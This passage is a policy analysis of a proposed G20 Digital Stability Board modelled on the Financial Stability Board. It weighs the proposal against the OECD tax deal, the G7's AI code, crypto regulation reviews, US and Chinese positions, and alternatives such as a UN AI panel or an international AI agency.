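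More than 130 countries agreed on both pillars in 2021. Pillar one would apply to companies with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. Countries where the customers are would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that 10%. For a company with revenue of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion, the threshold would be €10 billion, so these countries could tax a quarter of the other €20 billion, or €5 billion. A country with 2% of the company's sales could tax roughly €100 million of that. Under pillar two, large multinationals would pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate.

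Medhora and Samson acknowledged complaints about the deal. Critics considered the minimum rate too low. Rich countries had the first claim on the extra tax needed to reach the minimum, and poorer countries had to give up their own digital services taxes in return for a share under the new formula. Medhora and Samson suggested that India have the Digital Economy Working Group monitor the agreement and propose changes.

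Pillar one then stalled. Negotiators published a draft treaty in October 2023, but governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. In January 2025 President Donald Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. Pillar two has made more progress, and the European Union, Britain, Japan and others have put its minimum tax into law. But in January 2026 the countries in the OECD talks agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of pillar two's main rules. Other countries can still collect a top-up tax on profits those companies earn within their borders.

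The G20 helped most of the world agree on the text of a tax deal within a few years. It has achieved less on data and AI. But the pillar designed to tax platforms where their customers live has no treaty in force, largely because the country with the most to lose has not accepted it. The talks also ran through the OECD, which already had long experience of tax. As a precedent, they support giving the OECD or another established body a strong mandate at least as well as they support creating a new body.

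### The G7 as an alternative

Six months before Fay and Medhora took their plan to the G20, a group of companies made a similar proposal to the G7. Mastercard's *Setting principles for the digital economy* (2021) called for a Data and Technology Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board. More than 20 other companies supported it, including IBM, Visa, Toyota, Siemens and Zoom. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft were not among them.

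Governments would have used the forum to coordinate policy, starting with cybersecurity, cross-border data flows and AI. Like the Digital Stability Board, it would have drawn on the work of existing organisations and left lawmaking to national governments. The companies also suggested that it explore peer review of businesses as well as governments, an idea that Fay and Medhora included in their plan that September.

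The companies wanted the forum for different reasons than Fay and Medhora, who wanted to restrain powerful platforms. Mastercard and its partners worried mainly about governments regulating quickly, without enough expertise or coordination, and so imposing conflicting rules on international businesses. They also asked for regular private-sector participation, possibly through standing committees. Their proposal shows that many large firms also saw a coordination problem, and how easily a body built on the financial model could become a means of reducing regulation. The G7 did not create the forum.

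The G7 made progress on the same subjects. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD now collects reports from companies on how they apply the code. The G7 also arranged for the OECD to host further work on data free flow with trust. In both cases it used an existing organisation to keep the work going from one presidency to the next, something the G20's digital groups have found difficult.

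Canada's 2025 G7 presidency put more weight on using AI. At the Internet Governance Forum session *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025), a Canadian official listed its priorities as helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, preparing workers, dealing with AI's energy needs and forming partnerships with developing countries. CIGI led Think7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7, that year. A Think7 co-chair told the same session that there was still no strong multilateral agreement on "data free flow with trust", six years after the G20 took up the phrase.

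The session's moderator, who heads the policy institute Research ICT Africa, questioned the goal, arguing that free flows under present conditions would not be fair or trustworthy for both sides because African countries lack the means to correct an uneven spread of harms and opportunities. The G7 has no African member to make this argument.

The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. They are all wealthy democracies, so they can agree on a code of conduct more easily than the G20 can. But China, India and most developing countries are not members, and a code written without them repeats the problem that Medhora set out to solve. The G20 represents more of them, including through the African Union, which joined in 2023, but its agreements take longer to reach and are vaguer.

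In June 2025 the G7 agreed on the outline of an exemption for American companies from the minimum tax. The much larger group of countries in the OECD talks accepted the exemption about six months later, though many of them had little say in the original agreement.

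## Whether the board could be created and have any effect

Little published criticism seems to mention the Digital Stability Board by name. Even CIGI, where Fay and Medhora developed it, listed it in a summary note as one of several possible models, along with the Global Partnership on AI and social media councils. Doubts about shared expertise and about new formal institutions come from the wider debate on global governance, which rarely mentions the board. The other objections come from comparing the plan with the Financial Stability Board's record and with what the United States and China now want.

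### What bank regulators already shared

In 2021 Fay and Medhora compared the platforms with the banks of the 1990s and 2000s. Both became opaque global giants that largely followed their own rules. Governments had trusted self-interest and reputation to restrain the banks, and the financial crisis proved them wrong. The comparison is fair for the companies but weaker for their regulators, who would need to want roughly the same thing for a board to work.

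In *New Rules for a New World*, Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry (2021) compared nine fields of international cooperation. They put banking regulation and digital networks in the same category because countries have strong reasons to cooperate in both, but little law or formal machinery to make them do so. Cooperation has still worked fairly well in banking, but not in digital networks. They attribute the difference to the fact that governments do not agree on what the problem is in digital policy and have done little to build a shared body of knowledge. Of the nine fields, only migration has the same two weaknesses.

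Banks also benefit when their home country meets the Basel standards, the international rules on matters such as how much capital banks must hold. Regulators care about the health of foreign banks because their own banks deal with them, so a bank from a country that meets the standards finds it easier to enter foreign markets. Banks therefore want their country to get a good report. Search engines and social networks already operate abroad without having to show that their home country meets any such standards. Governments could start requiring this, but only through their own laws.

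Governments also disagree over values. The US constitution protects speech that many European countries prohibit as hate speech, and China represses dissent. Bank regulators who disagree about capital requirements can settle on a number in between, but a disagreement about whether people may criticise their government can't be settled that way. Agreement on cybersecurity is difficult for a different reason, because the governments that want safer software also use its flaws to spy on one another.

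Fay and Medhora's best answer is that the board would allow national variation and start with technical standards. The 2021 paper partly supports them. It suggests that the lack of a treaty need not be fatal, and a good annual report from the board could supply some of the missing common knowledge. Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry themselves propose a forum for data like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The forum would assess risks, evaluate solutions and make joint recommendations. The financial model therefore suits standards and risk assessment much better than online speech.

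### What the Financial Stability Board achieves without compulsion

Members of the Financial Stability Board agree on its non-binding recommendations by consensus, and each member then decides when and how to carry them out. Fay and Medhora argue that the Financial Stability Board still delivered a vast programme of reform against powerful interests in companies and governments.

Members have a mixed record of carrying out reforms. Randal Quarles, a former US central banker, assessed 15 years of reforms in the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). Members had almost finished reforming the market for derivatives that traders buy and sell directly from one another, and the remaining work was in places with a small share of the trading. But after nearly two decades, they had still not fully adopted Basel III, the bank rules that followed the crisis. Quarles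 warned of a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation".

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board and is governor of the Bank of England, is more positive. In *Strengthening global financial resilience*, Bailey (2025) argued that the reforms helped to contain the effects of the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the banking turmoil of 2023. Quarles proposes judging the reforms by how rarely governments and central banks have to rescue markets, which is a harder test. They had to do so in March 2020, partly because of weaknesses in investment funds and other firms outside the banking system.

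Crypto-assets are a closer test of what a digital board could do, because new kinds of company sell them online across borders and the technology changes faster than the law. The G20 asked for a common regulatory framework in 2023, and the Financial Stability Board published its recommendations that July. The Financial Stability Board (2025) later reviewed the progress of its members and of some countries that volunteered. It looked separately at stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar.

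| Stage reached by August 2025 | Jurisdictions, crypto markets and firms | Jurisdictions, global stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed | 4 | 4 |
| Framework final | 11 | 5 |

The first row includes China and Saudi Arabia, which prohibit crypto-asset activities, so it looks worse than it is. Few of the finished frameworks in the last row fully matched the recommendations, and many lacked thorough rules for riskier activities such as lending and margin trading, in which customers borrow to trade. Membership of the Financial Stability Board did not guarantee action. India, whose G20 presidency had commissioned the framework, had none of its own in place. Five of the 11 jurisdictions with final rules for crypto firms, among them Chile and Nigeria, were not members, although the non-members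 had volunteered for the review and so were probably keener than most to act.

The Financial Stability Board urged governments to hurry, because companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) attributed the uneven results to differences in legal systems, institutional capacity and policy priorities. Supervisors also had trouble working together across borders because they defined crypto-assets differently, several authorities might share responsibility within one country, and secrecy and privacy laws limited what they could tell one another. A digital board would face the same problems in more fields.

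Still, the review gave governments, investors and the public a useful comparison of what each country had done, which they would otherwise have had to compile themselves. This kind of monitoring does not require a treaty. Two years is also a short time to write financial law.

Some of these problems may also be fixable. Quarles's second report, in October 2026, attributed them to both national legal systems and the way the Financial Stability Board draws up its recommendations, according to FinWave Japan's *FSB、G20金融改革の実施停滞を検証* (2026). The report called for improvements in six areas, including clearer priorities. The Digital Stability Board would need that advice more than the Financial Stability Board, on which it is modelled, because its remit would range from data quality to elections.

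The derivatives reforms went well, but they followed a crisis that had caused alarm in every large financial centre. Crypto-assets had not yet caused a crisis on that scale, and the platforms have not either.

### Who would have a seat

The crypto review also shows that the Financial Stability Board is far from the "multistakeholder" body that Fay and Medhora describe. The review's drafting team came from central banks, finance ministries and regulators in member jurisdictions, and from the IMF and World Bank. The public could comment, but the team included no companies or civil society groups.

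Most countries have no seat on the Financial Stability Board, and South Africa is the only African member. The board consults outsiders through regional groups, and ten non-member jurisdictions, including Armenia, Lebanon and Uruguay, took part in its crypto review. They could have their progress assessed against the recommendations, but they had no vote in the plenary that approved those recommendations. Medhora objects to countries being in a similar position in digital policy.

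One reply is that the Digital Stability Board need not copy the membership of its model, the Financial Stability Board. In 2022 Fay and Medhora described the digital board as "representative" and said that including people from outside government was part of its value. But then they cannot rely so heavily on the financial precedent, because the Financial Stability Board's narrow membership probably helped it to reach agreement. Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry criticise financial regulation for depending too much on the major advanced economies and the major international banks, yet they count it among the successes. A digital board with far more countries, companies and campaigners would be fairer, but its members would find it harder to agree.

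### Washington, Beijing and the companies

The United States and China, home to the largest platforms, have little reason to accept outside scrutiny of them. Medhora has remarked that "politics matters", and in 2022 he and Fay conceded that there was "little appetite to create new global institutions". They argued, however, that it is hard to see how governments can deal with a problem as complex as digital governance without one. This argument supports the need for the board but gives the United States and China no reason to want it.

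American opposition has since hardened. The US government has used its G20 presidency to argue against new AI oversight bodies, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The panel can write reports but has no power over companies or governments. The US government opposed even this panel, so the milder version of the Digital Stability Board that Fay and Medhora proposed in 2022 is unlikely to win its support.

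China, by contrast, is willing to support new institutions, especially one it would host. It voted for the panel, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. But it is less open to outside scrutiny of its companies. Since 2020 it has restricted exports of the recommendation technology that apps such as TikTok use to choose what people see, and a 2021 law requires official approval before anyone hands data stored in China to foreign courts or police. A board that wanted to examine a Chinese platform's ranking system would have to get past rules of this kind.

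The defeat of the banks' opposition after 2008 encouraged Fay and Medhora to think that resistance from the platforms could be overcome too. But governments had unusual power over the banks because they had just rescued them with public money, and Google and Meta have needed no such rescue. The companies behind Mastercard's proposal to the G7 would probably support common standards, but there is little reason to think they would open their algorithms to inspectors.

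### Whether a new institution is the right tool

Miles Kahler, an American political scientist, doubts the whole approach. In *The Bretton Woods Moment—and Its Necessary Replacement* (2024), he argues that the conditions of 1944, including American dominance and closed economies, are gone, and that calls for another round of constitution-writing in that style "will fail". He thinks most cooperation now comes from informal, often small groups that mix governments with companies and campaigners. He expects any new Bretton Woods to be partial and gradual, built from below by many groups.

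Kahler writes about trade, finance and development and does not mention the Digital Stability Board. He cited the long negotiations over a pandemic treaty as a sign of how hard formal agreements had become, but the World Health Assembly has since adopted the treaty, in May 2025. It did so without the United States, and it left the sharing of disease samples and the resulting benefits to a later annex. So formal agreement is still possible, at least when countries put off the hardest part.

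Kahler's argument counts more against Medhora's slogan than against the board. He could accept the voluntary board proposed in the 2022 brief, but would presumably object to a select group of governments setting it up from the top. He also sees a need for formal organisations. He says near-universal bodies give collective action legitimacy and can keep the many smaller groups working towards the same goals. Fay and Medhora want the board to coordinate such groups, but a board created by the G20 would struggle to provide the legitimacy.

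Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry reached a similar view in September 2021, the month Fay and Medhora published their first joint brief. They wrote that "the world is not ready for a new Bretton Woods" because countries' preferences had grown further apart and rivalry between the United States and China had become permanent. They would overhaul existing institutions before replacing them, and base cooperation on shared interests more than shared values. They do suggest a Financial Stability Board for health, so they are not against all new boards.

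Kahler's account also suggests a way to proceed without an unwilling superpower. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, the other countries rebuilt the agreement without it. Willing governments could set up a Digital Stability Board in the same way and leave a place for the United States. If the European Union joined, the board would have some reach over American companies, because EU law lets the European Commission demand data from the largest platforms and explanations of how their algorithms work. But the board would then depend heavily on the EU, and developing countries would again be following one of the three data realms, though this time as members of the board.

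### What other bodies do, or would do

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and each year summarise research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others compare approaches, and the Assembly scheduled the first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All UN members can take part, so the UN is more representative than any G20 board could be. The panel would do much of the risk assessment proposed for the Digital Stability Board, but only for AI and only using information that researchers can get without special access to companies.

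Single-issue coalitions achieve more in their own fields. Competition authorities from about 130 countries align their methods through the International Competition Network, which has no power over them. Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry admire how much it has achieved, but worry that it may not survive disputes between China and the West. In 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of government institutes that runs joint tests of AI models. In November 2026 the Financial Stability Board itself issued 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions to consider when they adopt AI (Hodge 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). Specialists who already know each other can act without waiting for a broad agreement, but they work in the separate compartments that Fay and Medhora complain about.

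Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, have called for an international AI agency. Chesterman had earlier sketched one in his book *We, the Robots?* (2021), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they are not making weapons. Such an agency could set safety standards and check compliance, so it would be stronger than the Digital Stability Board on AI. It would also need more consent from the United States and China, and checking compliance would be harder than it is for nuclear technology because copies of a model are harder to count than uranium. Privacy, market power and most election problems would presumably fall outside its remit.

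| The board's function | Who performs it, or would | What nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate standards and policy | Single-issue coalitions; the proposed agency, for AI safety | Coordinate across AI, privacy, competition and online content |
| Monitor countries and platforms | OECD reporting on the G7 code; the proposed agency, for AI | Review platforms against the whole range of rules |
| Assess risks | UN panel and government AI institutes, for AI | Assess platforms using their internal data on behalf of all countries |
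| Try out new regulation | National regulators, with some cross-border trials in finance | Run international trials for digital policy in general |
| Pass on results | UN dialogue; OECD | Give poorer countries one source covering every field |

The gaps differ widely in what it would take to fill them. A single source of information for poorer countries would need money and competent staff, and the OECD already keeps a database of national AI policies that governments could extend to other subjects. International trials would need a few willing regulators. Reviewing platforms using their internal data would require legal powers, which the US and Chinese governments could most easily supply but have shown no sign of granting to anyone.
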